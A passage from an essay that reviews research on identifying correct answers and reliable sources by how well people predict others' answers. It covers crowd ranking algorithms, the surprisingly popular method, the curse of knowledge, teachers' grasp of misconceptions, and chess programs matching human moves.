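| Answers 3 | 0% | 44.8% | 11.2% |
| Answers 6 | 0% | 11.2% | 2.8% |

The 12 per cent, for instance, is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8. Nobody who answers 3 or 6 guesses 4, so 4 ranks first. The other two answers come from the same type, and people who answer 3 predict 6 as often as people who answer 6 predict 3, so the algorithm can separate these answers only by popularity. Kong and colleagues also tried a variant that can put several answers on one level, and it produced the same order on 138 of their 152 questions.

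Real answers don't fit the model exactly. For example, four people who answered 3 did guess 4. The algorithm therefore looks for the order with the smallest squared error. For any order, the closest upper-triangular matrix copies the counts on and above the diagonal and has zeros below it, so the error is the sum of the squared counts below the diagonal. The squared counts above and below the diagonal have the same total in every order, so the order with the largest sum above has the smallest error. In the three-answer example, the total is 1,090, and the best order leaves an error of 1,090 − 905 = 185.

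If people behave exactly as the model describes and each type has one answer of its own, the algorithm provably finds the right order of types. The proof doesn't depend on which answers are true, so Kong and colleagues needed experiments to find out whether the most sophisticated type is usually right.

### Four studies

Kong and colleagues asked people in China 152 questions through online questionnaires. The mathematics problems included classic puzzles and olympiad problems for primary schools. In the Go problems, respondents had to find the move that would save or kill a group of stones, and Kong and colleagues admitted only people who had solved a sample problem. The general-knowledge questions came from a television quiz, and the questions in the fourth study were about how to pronounce Chinese characters. Many respondents, especially in the first two studies, came from top universities.

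This is how often the top-ranked answer was correct, compared with plurality voting, which simply picks the most common answer:

| Study | Questions | Ranking correct | Plurality correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 35 | 29 | 24 |
| Go | 30 | 28 | 23 |
| General knowledge | 44 | 41 | 35 |
| Chinese pronunciation | 43 | 36 | 34 |
| Total | 152 | 134 | 116 |

The ranking was therefore right on 88 per cent of questions, and voting was right on 76 per cent. Squaring the counts seems to matter little. In Kong and colleagues' first analysis, an earlier version of the algorithm that added up the counts without squaring them got 129 of 147 questions right, compared with 110 for voting.

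Some of the mathematics problems are well-known trick questions, which the majority is likely to get wrong, so the ranking might have a smaller advantage on ordinary problems. But it did just as well in Go, where the problems have no famous wrong answers.

One of the traps was the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant may then switch to the remaining door. Switching wins the car with probability 2/3, but many people think the chance is 1/2. In the survey, 34 people gave the right answer and 35 said 1/2. Of the 34, 26 guessed that others would say 1/2, while only one of the 35 guessed that others would say 2/3. This is the predicted asymmetry, but some of those who were right may have heard the puzzle before, and people usually tell it together with the wrong answer.

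A pronunciation question produced a similar result. The character 滂 is pronounced *pāng*, but people often read it as *páng*, the pronunciation of a character that forms part of it. Fifteen people gave the right pronunciation and 16 the wrong one. Eleven of the 15 who were right predicted the others' mistake, while two of the 16 who were wrong predicted the right answer.

In the most lopsided example, 82 people were asked which river forms the border between China and North Korea. Of these, 74 said the Yalu. Only three gave the full answer, the Yalu and the Tumen, but the algorithm ranked it first. All three had predicted that others would say the Yalu, and nobody else had predicted that others would give the full answer. The algorithm compares numbers of people, not proportions, so if three of the 74 had predicted the full answer, the two answers would have tied and the tie-break would have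 favoured the Yalu.

The score also depends on the answer key. Kong and colleagues asked for the date of the New Year in the Middle Ages and counted 1 April as correct because a national test in China gave that answer. The algorithm ranked 1 April first. But the year began on different dates in different parts of medieval Europe, including 25 December, so on this question the ranking may have found the people who knew the expected answer.

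All these answers are short, so they are easy to compare. Kong and colleagues also asked a class of students why bar chairs are high, and had to group the replies by hand. The most common reason was that the bar counter is high, while the top-ranked reason was better eye contact with people who are standing. That question has no answer key, so the result doesn't show whether the ranking works on explanations.

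### The taxicab problem

In a city where 85 per cent of taxis are green and the rest are blue, a witness reports seeing a blue one. She is right 80 per cent of the time. How likely is it that the taxi was blue? By Bayes' rule, the answer is

(0.15 × 0.8) / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2) = 0.12 / 0.29 ≈ 41%

The most popular answer was 80 per cent, which does not account for how rare blue taxis are. Kong and colleagues' algorithm ranked the answers 41, 50, 80, 12, 15 and 20 per cent, in that order.

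The people at the top predicted the common mistake but not the rarer ones. Of the 16 who answered 41, five guessed that others would answer 80, and none guessed 12, 15 or 20. The 80 people who answered 80 made 16 guesses of 12, 19 of 15 and five of 20. Peking University's *What If The Majority Is Wrong?*, a summary of the research, concludes that experts may fail to predict laypeople's answers even when people in the middle can. The pattern is irregular even in the lower ranks, where none of the 48 people who answered 12 guessed 20, but three of the 21 who answered 15 did.

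Surprisingly, nobody at the top of the ranking guessed that others would answer 12 per cent, which is the numerator of the fraction above. Anyone who uses that fraction to get 41 has already calculated 12, and should find it easy to imagine someone stopping there.

Kong and colleagues suggest that the top group may have been too small, or that it takes a lot of effort to imagine how people at a very different level think. A simpler reason may also be that the 16 people at the top made only five guesses at other answers between them, and it was natural to use those on the most common mistake. People who had answered 80 themselves had only less common answers left to guess. The top group might have named more mistakes if the questionnaire had asked for a list.

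The size of the groups also affected the ranking. Nobody who answered 41 guessed 50, or the reverse, so 41 came first only because it had 16 supporters and 50 had eight. About a fifth of the people who answered 80 guessed 12, and about the same share of those who answered 12 guessed 80. The algorithm put 80 higher because more people had given that answer. Arguably, the people who answered 12 were closer to the right method, since they had used both pieces of information.

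### When the ranking fits badly

The error that remains after the algorithm finds the best order is called the *lack-of-fit*. Kong and colleagues found that it was generally smaller when the top-ranked answer was correct, and they propose it as an index of reliability. A judge can calculate it without knowing any of the right answers.

Kong and colleagues asked which Chinese dynasty first called its ruler *wang*. The right answer was the Shang, but the algorithm chose the Zhou, and the most common answer, the Xia, was also wrong. These three dynasties followed one another and people usually mention them together, so people could guess the others' answers. Of the 28 people who said Zhou, 12 predicted that others would say Shang, and of the 23 who said Shang, nine predicted Zhou. Kong and colleagues describe this as a case where people agree to disagree, and say the method doesn't apply to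 such cases or to questions with only a few possible answers.

Dividing the error by the sum of the squared off-diagonal counts makes it comparable across questions with different numbers of respondents. The normalized error is 0 for the border question, 1.5 per cent for Monty Hall, 15 per cent for the rolling circle and 28 per cent for the dynasties. An error of 28 per cent gives a judge good reason not to trust the ranking for the dynasties question.

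A good fit is less informative, because answers can form a clear order even if all of them are wrong. Suppose the 16 people who answered 4 had not taken part in the circle survey. The algorithm would then have put 2 first, and the index would still have been 15 per cent, so the judge could not have told from it that the right answer was missing.

### From a crowd to two sources

A judge with only two sources has one guess from each, or a few, and no counts to rank. The circle survey can show roughly what difference this makes. Suppose the judge picks one person at random from those who answered 3 and another from those who gave some other answer, and applies the two-way prediction test. If a correct prediction means that the other person's answer is among the guesses, the results are:

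| Rival answer | Its supporters who guessed 3 | Supporters of 3 who guessed it | Test picks the rival | Test picks 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 69% | 3% | 67% | 1% |
| 2 | 63% | 1% | 62% | 1% |
| 6 | 48% | 21% | 38% | 11% |
| 9 | 33% | 16% | 28% | 10% |
| 1 | 18% | 4% | 18% | 3% |

When the choice is between 4 and 3, the test picks the right answer, 4, two-thirds of the time and almost never picks 3. But it also favours each of the other answers over 3, although they are just as wrong. Since 3 is the obvious answer, even people who made a different mistake could predict that others would give it. The test might therefore work against the right answer when the obvious answer is correct.

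The crowd ranking put 6, 9 and 1 below 3, because 3 had far more supporters, who made more guesses in total. If the algorithm used proportions instead of counts, 3 would drop to last place. Answers 4, 6 and 1 would tie for first, and the tie-break would choose 6, the most popular of them. The algorithm's success on this question therefore depended partly on the size of the crowd.

A crowd can also rank two answers when neither answer's supporters predict the other. Nobody who answered 4 predicted that others would say 6, 9 or 1, and nobody who gave those answers predicted 4. A judge with only two sources, one saying 4 and the other 6, would therefore get no verdict. In the crowd, 4 ranks above 6 because 4 ranks above 3 and 3 ranks above 6. If the judge paired a random supporter of 4 with a random person who disagreed, the test would pick 4 about 45 per cent of the time, pick the other answer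 less than 1 per cent of the time, and give no verdict the rest of the time.

These figures may underestimate what two sources can do. The survey asked people to predict "other people", so they had reason to name the most common answer. Someone who knows something about how a particular person thinks might predict that person's answer more accurately. But a judge with only one pair of answers can't calculate a useful lack-of-fit, and one odd guess can decide the result.

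## Whether people who are right predict others better

If you ask a group of people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most will probably say yes. The capital is Harrisburg, and many who know this also know that they are in a minority. Prelec, Seung and McCoy used this in their *surprisingly popular* method (*Nature*, 2017), which picks the answer that more people give than the group predicted.

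### The surprisingly popular answer

In *Extracting more wisdom from the crowd*, McCoy (2018) explains the method with a model of two possible worlds, one where Philadelphia is the capital and one where it isn't. People know how the vote would go in each world, but not which world they live in. Suppose 20 people in 21 would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and two in three would say yes if it weren't. Everyone starts out believing there is a 7/12 chance that Philadelphia is the capital, then updates on what they remember. By Bayes' rule, those who say yes end up 2/3 sure of their answer, and those who say no end up 5/6 sure.

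To predict the vote, each person averages the two worlds according to how likely they think each one is:

Yes voters: 2/3 × 20/21 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 6/7, or 86 per cent yes

No voters: 1/6 × 20/21 + 5/6 × 2/3 = 5/7, or 71 per cent yes

On average, people predict that 81 per cent will say yes, but only 67 per cent do. "No" is more popular than people expected, so the method picks it.

McCoy pairs the Philadelphia question with one about Columbia, which really is the capital of South Carolina. In his example, the votes and people's confidence are the same for both questions. This is possible if people initially give Columbia only a 1/3 chance of being the capital, and one in six would vote yes if it weren't.

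| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | No | Yes |
| People who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Yes vote predicted by yes voters | 86% | 50% |
| Yes vote predicted by no voters | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

A judge can tell the two questions apart by the predictions but not by the votes or confidence, so no way of weighting votes by confidence will get both right.

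In both columns, the people who are right also predict the vote better. This always happens in the model. Let q be the probability that someone gives to the truth, a the actual share of yes votes, and c the share there would be in the other world. The prediction is qa + (1 − q)c, so it misses by

(1 − q) × |c − a|

The first factor is how much the person doubts the truth, and the second is how differently people would have voted if the truth were different. Since the second factor is the same for everyone, whoever doubts the truth least predicts best. This result requires everyone to agree on a and c, which is a form of the common-prior assumption. If people would vote the same way whatever the truth was, everyone would predict equally well and the judge would learn nothing from the predictions.

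People don't have to be good Bayesians for the method to work. McCoy considers people who predict the vote in the world they think more likely and ignore the other. Those who are right about Philadelphia would then predict the vote exactly, and the rest would expect 95 per cent to say yes.

Prelec, Seung and McCoy tested the method on 490 items. They asked three groups about the 50 state capitals, another group about 80 general-knowledge statements, and dermatologists whether 80 skin lesions were malignant. Art professionals and students also estimated whether each of 90 artworks cost more than $30,000. The method made 21 per cent fewer errors than majority voting. Majority voting often missed expensive art because nearly all the professionals leaned towards low prices. An average professional had a 30 per cent chance of recognising a $100,000 work as expensive, but a majority vote of professionals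 did so only 10 per cent of the time. The method corrected for this by, in effect, lowering the share of votes needed for "expensive" from 50 per cent to about 25.

Errors fell by 48 per cent on the state capitals but by only 14 per cent on general knowledge, where people mostly predicted votes close to an even split. The economist Aurélien Baillon anticipated this problem in an article by MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences. If people have no idea what others think and guess 50 per cent, the surprisingly popular answer is the same as the majority's answer.

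The method picks an answer without scoring the people who gave it. Someone who predicts the vote accurately has no more influence than someone who predicts it badly, and may have less. A no voter who expected everyone else to say yes would push the result further towards "no" than one who correctly expected 67 per cent to. In the MIT article, Prelec summarises the argument roughly as "people who expect to be in the minority deserve some extra attention". This criterion is weaker than the two-way prediction test, which also requires the expectation to be correct.

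### Scoring people

Prelec had proposed a way to score individuals in 2004, the *Bayesian Truth Serum*. Its *information score* rewards people for giving a surprisingly popular answer. Everyone who gives answer k receives

log (share of people who gave k / geometric mean of the predicted shares for k)

In the Philadelphia example, using natural logarithms, this is 0.62 for no voters and −0.19 for yes voters. A second part scores each person's own prediction by adding up, over all the answers,

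actual share × log (predicted share / actual share)

The prediction score is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other. People who vote no get −0.01 and people who vote yes get −0.11. Their total scores are 0.61 and −0.31, a difference of 0.92, which is the natural logarithm of 2.5. People who vote no give the truth a probability of 5/6, which is 2.5 times the 1/3 given by people who vote yes. The difference in total scores therefore gives the exact ratio of these probabilities, and whoever calculates it doesn't need to know the truth.

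This exact match depends on a very large crowd that behaves as the model describes. The information score also can't distinguish between people who gave the same answer. To find out who knows more, a judge would have to compare their predictions or add up their scores over many questions.

In *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, McCoy and Prelec (2017) estimate each person's expertise directly. In their model, expertise runs from 0 to 1, and higher expertise makes a person more likely to have the right evidence. For example, if 40 per cent of people with no expertise have the right evidence, 70 per cent of people with an expertise of 0.5 have it. They fitted the model to the same 490 items without using the right answers. Among the 220 participants, estimated expertise had a correlation of 0.79 with actual accuracy.

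This figure is weaker evidence about meta-predictions than it seems. The model assumes that everyone's predictions are equally noisy, so it doesn't rate anyone higher for predicting well. It uses the predictions to work out which answers are probably right, then rates people mostly by whether they gave those answers. An older model that uses only people's answers did almost as well at identifying experts, with a correlation of 0.74. But that model relied partly on people's tendency to say yes. When McCoy and Prelec reversed half the questions in the data, its answers were no better than chance in four of the seven studies. Their own model also depends on the predictions, and without them it gives nearly the same results as majority voting.

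Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020), in *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, use a simpler rule. Each person gives the probability that a statement is true and estimates the average probability that others will give. The weight of a person's forecast is the gap between the two numbers. If Alice says 20 per cent and expects others to say 70, her weight is 50. If Bob says 80 and expects 75, his weight is 5. Their combined forecast is

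(50 × 20 + 5 × 80) / 55 ≈ 25 per cent

while a simple average gives 50. Martinie and colleagues then push the result towards certainty with a standard formula, which turns 25 per cent into about 6.

The idea is that someone with strong private evidence holds a belief far from what common knowledge alone would suggest. Martinie and colleagues tested it with 459 people on 500 school-level science statements. On a scale from 0 to 100, the weighted forecasts scored about 6 points higher than simple averages given the same final adjustment. The difference was about 9 points on the hardest statements.

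But Alice would get the same weight even if her estimate of the others were completely wrong. Carol, who trusted a worthless clue in the earlier example, would also get a lot of weight, because the clue has moved her far from Bob. The rule works when people who expect to differ from the crowd usually have a good reason, which was apparently true of the science statements. *Hidden Experts in the Crowd* (Wilkening, Martinie and Howe, 2022) modified the surprisingly popular method to take confidence into account, and found that people who were right more often on similar questions had more influence on the result. Neither scheme checks whether anybody predicted the others correctly.

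### Which camp predicts the crowd

Zhang, Jahani and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Meta-Prediction Accuracy*, check whether people who are right predict others better. As before, people say how likely a statement is to be true and estimate the average probability that others will give. The judge divides them into a "true" camp, who say more than 50 per cent, and a "false" camp, who say less. He averages the estimates within each camp and sides with the camp whose result is closer to the actual average for the whole group.

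In one example, four people think a statement is true and two think it is false. The six give it an average probability of 60 per cent. The "true" camp's estimates of that average had a mean of 75 per cent, 15 points too high, while the "false" camp's had a mean of 55, 5 points too low. The judge picks "false", against the majority, because that camp's estimate was closer.

Zhang and colleagues applied the rule to existing data. In one dataset, 89 people had judged 50 statements claiming that a state's largest city is its capital, which is true for only 17 states. The other was the set of 500 science statements. These are the numbers of wrong answers:

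| Method | 50 state capitals | 500 science statements |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 24 | 114 |
| Average probability | 23 | 126 |
| More confident camp | 11 | 90 |
| Surprisingly popular | 7 | 81 |
| Minimal pivoting | 5 | 103 |
| Knowledge weighting | 3 | 98 |
| Knowledge weighting, robust to outliers | 15 | 113 |
| Camp that predicts better | 2 | 79 |

Minimal pivoting moves the average forecast away from what people expected others to say. Knowledge weighting gives people's forecasts different weights based on what they expected others to say.

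The rule made only two errors on the 50 statements about state capitals, but these statements suit it unusually well. People tend to assume that a state's largest city is its capital, so majority voting made more errors than the 17 that would result from always answering "false". Half the science statements were true, and nobody had chosen them to mislead people in one direction. On these, the rule still made 31 per cent fewer errors than majority voting, but only two fewer errors than the surprisingly popular method.

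Being right and predicting well are also associated in individuals. On the state capitals, each extra percentage point of error in predicting the crowd went with a 0.81 percentage point higher chance of being wrong (b = 0.814, 95% CI 0.59 to 1.04). Zhang and colleagues adjusted for differences between questions and between people, so this result means that the same person tends to predict the crowd better on the questions they get right. It doesn't directly show that people who know more overall predict better, although Zhang and colleagues say that including differences between people would make the association stronger.

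One explanation for some of this is the *false consensus effect*, people's tendency to assume that others agree with them. McCoy and Prelec describe an experiment in which students said whether they would walk around campus wearing a sign that said "Repent". Those who were willing expected 61 per cent of others to be willing too, while those who refused expected 30 per cent. If everyone assumes that others agree with them, the majority will look like good predictors just because they are the majority, and on easy questions the majority is usually right.

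But this can't explain the results on the 33 states where the largest city isn't the capital. Majority voting got 24 of these wrong, and people who were right still predicted the crowd better. The association was weaker there (0.57) than on the other 17 states (1.02). It also tended to weaken as the science statements got harder, from 0.85 at the easiest level to 0.57 at the hardest. Zhang and colleagues suggest that on harder questions, people who know the answer have more trouble estimating how many others do.

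They also offer a proof that the camp with the right answer will predict better, but it assumes what it needs to show. The assumption is that being right is negatively correlated with prediction error. If a share p of people are right, the covariance between being right and the error equals

p(1 − p) × (average error of those who are right − average error of those who are wrong)

Saying that this is negative is the same as saying that the people who are right have smaller errors on average. The proof also uses the average of individual errors, while the rule uses the error of each camp's average, which can be different. If half a camp guesses 40 per cent, the other half guesses 80, and the answer is 60, the camp's average is exactly right although everyone in it missed by 20 points. The two-worlds model gives a better theoretical reason to expect the association, and the data provide better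 evidence for it.

### Do people trust the better predictors?

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether people would use this information if they had it. About 800 participants estimated the probability that each of the 50 state-capital statements was true, read a message about an earlier group's answers, and estimated again. One set of participants learned the majority's answer, a second learned which camp was more confident, and a third learned which camp had more accurately predicted the average of other people's estimates. A fourth set read that a coin flip had come up "true" or "false", but the researchers had secretly fixed the result to match the better predictors' answer every time.

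Participants who heard about the better predictors improved the most. After adjusting for how wrong people were at the start, those who heard about the majority improved by 7 percentage points less than they did, those who heard about the coin by 3 points less, and those who heard about confidence by 2.5 points less.

The better predictors were right on 48 of the 50 statements, so anyone who followed them would improve, even without understanding why. The coin gave the same advice, so comparing the two helps to show whether people treated good prediction as a sign of knowledge. They did, moving about 5 points further towards the better predictors than towards the coin. But they moved about as far towards the more confident camp. People improved more with the better predictors than with the more confident camp, and this seems to be largely because the advice was better. However, on the ten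 statements where the two messages disagreed, people moved further towards the better predictors.

A second experiment, with 1,001 people, complicates this. The messages now included the winning camp's average probability, and a random number generator, again secretly matched, replaced the coin. Estimates improved by 12.7 points for people told about the better predictors, and by almost as much for those told the number was random. Zhang and colleagues think participants noticed that the numbers were too good to be random. People may also move their estimates towards any number they see. Either way, the experiment doesn't confirm that people understand what good prediction of others means.

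### Predicting games and elections

All the studies so far used questions that somebody in the crowd could have known the answer to. The results for future events are much less impressive. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, asked students about American football games, online workers about the 2018 US midterm elections, and basketball fans, along with some sport psychology students, about professional basketball. They also gave everyone a knowledge test. These are the shares of events that each method predicted correctly:

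| Group | Events | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football, everyone | 216 | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| Football, high scorers on the test | 216 | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| Elections, everyone | 110 | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| Elections, self-declared experts | 110 | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| Elections, high scorers on the test | 110 | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| Basketball, everyone | 465 | 65.9% | 67.3% |

The surprisingly popular method did slightly better than voting among people with proven knowledge, and no better or worse among the rest. Its largest advantage was three or four elections. Rutchick and colleagues also describe an earlier football study by Lee, Danileiko and Vi, in which simple voting beat the method even among people who called themselves extremely knowledgeable.

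The other methods gave similar results on basketball data. Martinie and colleagues found no significant advantage for their weighting scheme on college basketball games, and noted that the data didn't seem to include any experts. Zhang and colleagues' rule got 29 of 120 such games wrong, compared with 30 for majority voting. People who picked the winner predicted others better, but the association was only about a quarter as strong as for the state capitals, and people's own confidence was a better guide to who was right.

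This may be because, in the two-worlds model, a meta-prediction carries information only if people would have voted differently had the truth been different. If Philadelphia were the capital, many people would have learned that at school and answered differently. But a last-minute shot that decides a basketball game can't affect what anyone said the day before. The teams' strengths can, but fans mostly know about those already.

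Small studies may also miss a real advantage. McCoy simulated ideal Bayesians answering 50 questions in groups of 30. The surprisingly popular method was better than voting in theory, but the difference was statistically significant in only about 40 per cent of the simulated studies. Rutchick and colleagues used more than 50 events, but their participants were not ideal Bayesians.

Luck makes it hard to identify good forecasters by any method. Someone who gives an event its true probability of 5 per cent will look wrong if it happens. *WOMAC* (2025) therefore proposes to score forecasters against a combination of everyone's forecasts instead of the outcomes. *Reciprocal scoring*, which Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, rewards forecasters for predicting what another group of forecasters will say. It is useful for questions nobody can ever check, such as what would have happened under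 a different policy. But a high score may reflect knowledge of other forecasters rather than of the subject.

### Learning from other people's answers

In the election study, people who called themselves experts did worse than the crowd as a whole. The best-known research on how people misjudge their own ability is *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999). In several experiments, the lowest scorers on a test greatly overestimated how well they had done compared with others, while the highest scorers underestimated it somewhat.

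One of these experiments bears directly on the two-way test. Students took a grammar test and estimated how they ranked. Some weeks later, Kruger and Dunning invited the top and bottom quarters back, asked them to mark tests that other students had completed, and then had them rank themselves again. The best students raised their estimates, which brought them closer to their actual ranks. The worst students didn't lower theirs. Kruger and Dunning concluded that the best students had assumed others were doing well too, and learned otherwise from reading their answers. They thought the worst students couldn't use the answers to correct their estimates because they didn't recognise good grammar.

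This only partly helps a judge. The better students could recognise other people's mistakes, as the test requires, but they had not anticipated how many there would be. This matters because the two-way test asks for predictions before the sources have seen each other's answers.

The main result also has a simpler statistical explanation. Suppose everybody guesses they are at the 65th percentile, whatever their ability. The worst quarter are at about the 12th percentile on average, so they overestimate themselves by more than 50 points. The best quarter are at about the 88th and underestimate themselves by more than 20. The graph would look much like Kruger and Dunning's, even though nobody has more insight than anybody else. Luck adds to the effect, because the lowest scorers include people who know more than their result suggests. These objections are weaker against the marking experiment,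 which compared two estimates by the same person. But it had fewer than twenty people in each group, and because the best students had ranked themselves too low, any correction to their estimates had to be upwards.

A judge could also try showing each source the other's answer and asking again. *Leveraging Collective Advice-Taking Behavior to Infer Accuracy* develops a method of this kind for crowds. The method finds clusters of people with similar estimates, shows everyone a piece of advice such as the group's average, and uses their reactions to identify the more accurate cluster.

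### From two camps to two people

The surprisingly popular method fails with only two people. If they disagree, the vote is split evenly, so the method picks whoever expects their own answer to be less popular. A person could win nearly every disagreement by predicting that very few people would share their answer.

Zhang and colleagues' rule carries over better. Suppose Alice and Bob each estimate the average of their two probabilities. Alice knows her own probability, p, so if she thinks Bob's is b, her estimate is (p + b)/2. If Bob's is really B, her estimate is off by |b − B|/2, half her error about him. Bob's estimate is likewise off by half his error about her. The rule therefore picks whoever predicts the other more accurately, so it is a version of the two-way test that uses probabilities.

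The success rate for camps doesn't carry over to individuals, because averaging a camp's estimates removes most of the noise. Suppose the right camp estimates 55 per cent on average, the wrong camp estimates 75, and the truth is 60. Suppose also that estimates within each camp are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 points. With 25 people in each camp, the right camp's average will be closer to the truth about 96 per cent of the time, but with one person from each, the person from the right camp will be closer only 57 per cent of the time.

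The state-capital data suggest something similar. Suppose two people are right about half the time on average, and one predicts the crowd 10 points more accurately than the other. The coefficient of 0.81 implies that their chances of being right are about 54 and 46 per cent. If they disagree and their errors are independent, the better predictor is right about 58 per cent of the time. A gap of 20 points would raise this to about 66 per cent.

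A judge with two sources can't average over more people, but he can ask them more questions. In the example with normally distributed estimates, if the same person were right on every question, a majority of 25 comparisons would favour that person about three times in four. A single comparison between two camps of 25 people is still far more reliable.

These figures might be too pessimistic, since the participants were predicting a crowd of strangers, and a source may know something about the person they disagree with. They might also be too optimistic, because some participants knew the state capitals and others were guessing, while a judge who consults two specialists has usually excluded the guessers already. If both specialists know nearly the same things, their predictions will differ less, and more of the difference will be noise.

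## When knowing the truth and knowing others' mistakes come apart

The two-way prediction test can mislead a judge when a source knows the truth but misjudges what other people think, or when it knows exactly what other people think but doesn't know the truth.

### The curse of knowledge

To predict what Bob will say, Alice has to set aside what she knows and he doesn't. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, tested whether people can do this. They gave 51 business students reports on eight companies, written in January 1980, and asked them to predict each company's earnings per share for that year. Other students later read the same reports with the actual earnings added and had to estimate the first group's average prediction, which required ignoring the actual earnings.

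They couldn't. Their estimates generally fell between what the first group had predicted and what the company had really earned. In terms of Alice and Bob, Camerer and colleagues describe the bias as

Alice's estimate of Bob's forecast = w × Alice's own forecast + (1 − w) × Bob's forecast

If w is 0, Alice ignores all her extra information, as the law of iterated expectations requires. If w is 1, she assumes that Bob knows everything she knows. Camerer and colleagues call any value above 0 the *curse of knowledge*.

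One of the companies, Diamond Shamrock, shows how the curse might work. It earned $3.37 a share in 1979, and the report mentioned that an acquisition had reduced this by about 30 cents and would have less effect in 1980. The company earned $3.66 in 1980. Someone who knows this will notice the remark about the 30 cents and may think that any careful reader would have predicted about $3.67. A reader who doesn't know it has no reason to single out that remark.

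The students earned a dollar for each estimate within 10 per cent of the right average, so they had a reason to try. Telling some of them the right average after each company made no difference to the bias. The bias was about half as large among students who traded assets that paid out the first group's average prediction, partly because the less biased traders made more of the bids and offers. Students who never learned the actual earnings estimated the first group's predictions without any systematic bias. This is a problem for the test, because they predicted better than the students who knew more.

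The test can still work despite some of this bias. In Kong's example, the better-informed forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain and the other gives 30. If Alice is the better informed and her w is ½, she expects Bob to say 50 and misses by 20 points. Bob expects her to say 30 and misses by 40. Her error is w times the gap between their forecasts and his is the whole gap, so a judge who measures errors will still prefer her unless w reaches 1. Kong's rule fails here because it requires an exact match. Neither source achieves one, so a judge following the rule adopts the forecast of whichever source is listed second.

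Answers such as 3 and 4 have no possible answer between them. If Alice thinks 4 is obvious, both sources predict agreement and the judge gets no verdict. Bob wins only if he also predicts her answer. The curse of knowledge will therefore often leave the judge undecided, but seldom lead him to the wrong source.

### Forgetting what was hard

Experience can make the problem worse. In a 1999 study, Pamela Hinds had people predict how long beginners would take to learn simple tasks on a mobile phone. The tasks included saving and erasing a voicemail message, according to OpenSesame, a training company. The more expert people were, the more they underestimated the time. Hinds suggested that people with intermediate expertise may predict beginners best. If that is true in general, a judge who compares how well an expert and a competent amateur predict beginners may prefer the amateur.

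Tullis and Feder (2022), in *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, found that people overestimated what others knew by more as they learned the answers themselves. They had 131 students answer 40 trivia questions, showed them the right answers, and asked what percentage of other students would know each answer without studying it. The students went through the same questions three times. Their own scores rose from 43 to 88 per cent, and their average estimate for other students rose from 53 to 57 per cent, although the true figure was 44. They also became slightly worse at telling which questions others would find hard, as the correlation between their estimates and the real difficulty fell from 0.55 to 0.49.

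Tullis and Feder argue that these students' own experience had stopped being informative, not that the students relied on it too much. In the first round, a student who struggled with a question could infer that others would struggle too. By the third round, the students struggled with hardly any questions and had no better evidence to use. They did rely less on their own experience as they learned, but this didn't make their estimates more accurate. If this explanation is right, a judge can't cure the curse of knowledge by warning Alice about it, because she needs evidence about the mistakes people make.

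It also weakens the argument that anyone who answers 4 to the rolling circle puzzle must have considered 3 first. That is plausible for someone who solved the puzzle recently, but a mathematician who has known the answer for years may have forgotten that 3 is a tempting answer.

### Teachers who know the answer but not the mistake

The two-way test requires naming the mistake people will make, rather than estimating how many will be wrong. In 2013, Philip Sadler and colleagues measured this ability in American science teachers. Sadler and Gerhard Sonnert describe the study in *Understanding Misconceptions*, an article for the American Federation of Teachers. The data cover 181 teachers and their 9,556 pupils, aged about 12 to 14. Everyone answered the same multiple-choice questions, and the teachers also picked the wrong answer they thought pupils would choose most often.

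On 12 of the 20 questions, at least half the pupils who were wrong chose the same wrong answer. A sample question asks what happened to the wax of a candle that has burned down. The right answer is that it turned into invisible gases, but 59 per cent of pupils said that it had all melted and dripped to the bottom of the holder, and only 17 per cent were right. These are the teachers' results on the 12 questions:

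| | Named the commonest mistake | Did not name it |
|---|---|---|
| Knew the right answer | 40.7% | 41.8% |
| Did not know it | 2.0% | 15.5% |

Teachers who knew the right answer to a question also named pupils' most common mistake about 49 per cent of the time, compared with about 11 per cent for teachers who didn't know the answer. Sadler and Sonnert conclude that knowing the subject is necessary but not sufficient for knowing pupils' misconceptions.

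The word "necessary" may be too strong. Most of the teachers who got a question wrong had chosen the pupils' most common wrong answer. They were then asked which *wrong* answer pupils would choose, so they had little reason to name the one they believed was right. If they had been asked "What will most pupils say?", many would have given their own answer and correctly predicted the pupils'. The 2 per cent figure therefore partly reflects how the researchers worded the question.

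Teachers who knew the science still failed to identify the most common wrong answer about half the time, even though they had taught for more than 15 years on average and a random guess among the four wrong answers would have been right a quarter of the time. If a teacher who understands candles disagreed with one who thinks the wax melted and dripped, these figures suggest that the test would produce a verdict in at most about half of such cases. The verdict would usually be right, because a teacher who holds the misconception has little reason to expect the other to say "invisible gases". This is only a rough guide, since the teachers were predicting pupils' answers and not each other's.

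A judge should also test the sources on the subject they disagree about. Sadler and Sonnert found that a teacher's knowledge of electrical circuits, and of the misconceptions about them, had little to do with how well that teacher taught chemical reactions.

### Chess engines and human moves

Knowledge and the ability to predict others' mistakes are easier to measure separately in chess than in trivia or science lessons. Ratings measure how well each person plays, computers can evaluate every move, and websites store billions of moves by players of all levels. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) took positions from human games on the chess site Lichess and counted how often different programs chose the move the human had made.

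They compared three kinds of program. Stockfish is a chess engine that searches through possible continuations. Leela is a neural network that learned by playing against itself. At full strength, both play far better than any person. Maia has a similar design to Leela's, but McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained it on human games to predict the next human move. They made nine versions, each from 12 million games by players of roughly the same rating. The table shows the best match rate that the weakest and strongest versions tested achieved against players of any one level:

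| Program | Weakest version | Strongest version |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 39.1% | 41.1% |
| Leela | 26.3% | 46.0% |
| Maia | 50.8% | 52.9% |

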